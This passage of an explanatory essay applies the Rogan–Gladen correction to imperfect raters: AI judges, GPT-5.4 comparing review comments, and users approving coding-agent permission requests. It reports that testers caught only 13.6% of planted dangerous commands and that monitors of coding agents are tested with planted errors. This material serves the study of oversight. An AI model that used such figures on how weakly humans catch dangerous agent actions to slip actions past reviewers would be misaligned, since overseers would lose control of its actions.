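Two papers have used parts of the method, but to correct the verdicts of software rather than people's reactions. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to AI models that mark other models' answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to GPT-5.4's judgements of whether pairs of review comments were similar. GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 others, and the paper used those rates to correct the model's counts for 65,704 pairs.

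Evaluators have also planted errors to test the AI monitors that watch coding agents. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which ran some of those tests, write that no comparable test of the human reviewers behind the monitors is public. The Anthropic trial described earlier comes close to such a test for ordinary users. Its testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, which gives an estimate of s, and real users refuse 3% of permission requests, which gives a value of r. Without f, these two figures are of almost no use for estimating hazard. The formula implies that 22% of requests are dangerous if users never refuse a harmless one, but about 1% if they refuse 2.9% of harmless ones.

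No published study of robotaxis or delivery robots appears to have corrected counts of bystanders' reactions using measured values of s and f. Operators may have done this privately, since their cars record the people around them. Outsiders can't do it with California's new reports, because these leave out other road users' reactions and include no sample of encounters in which nobody reacted.
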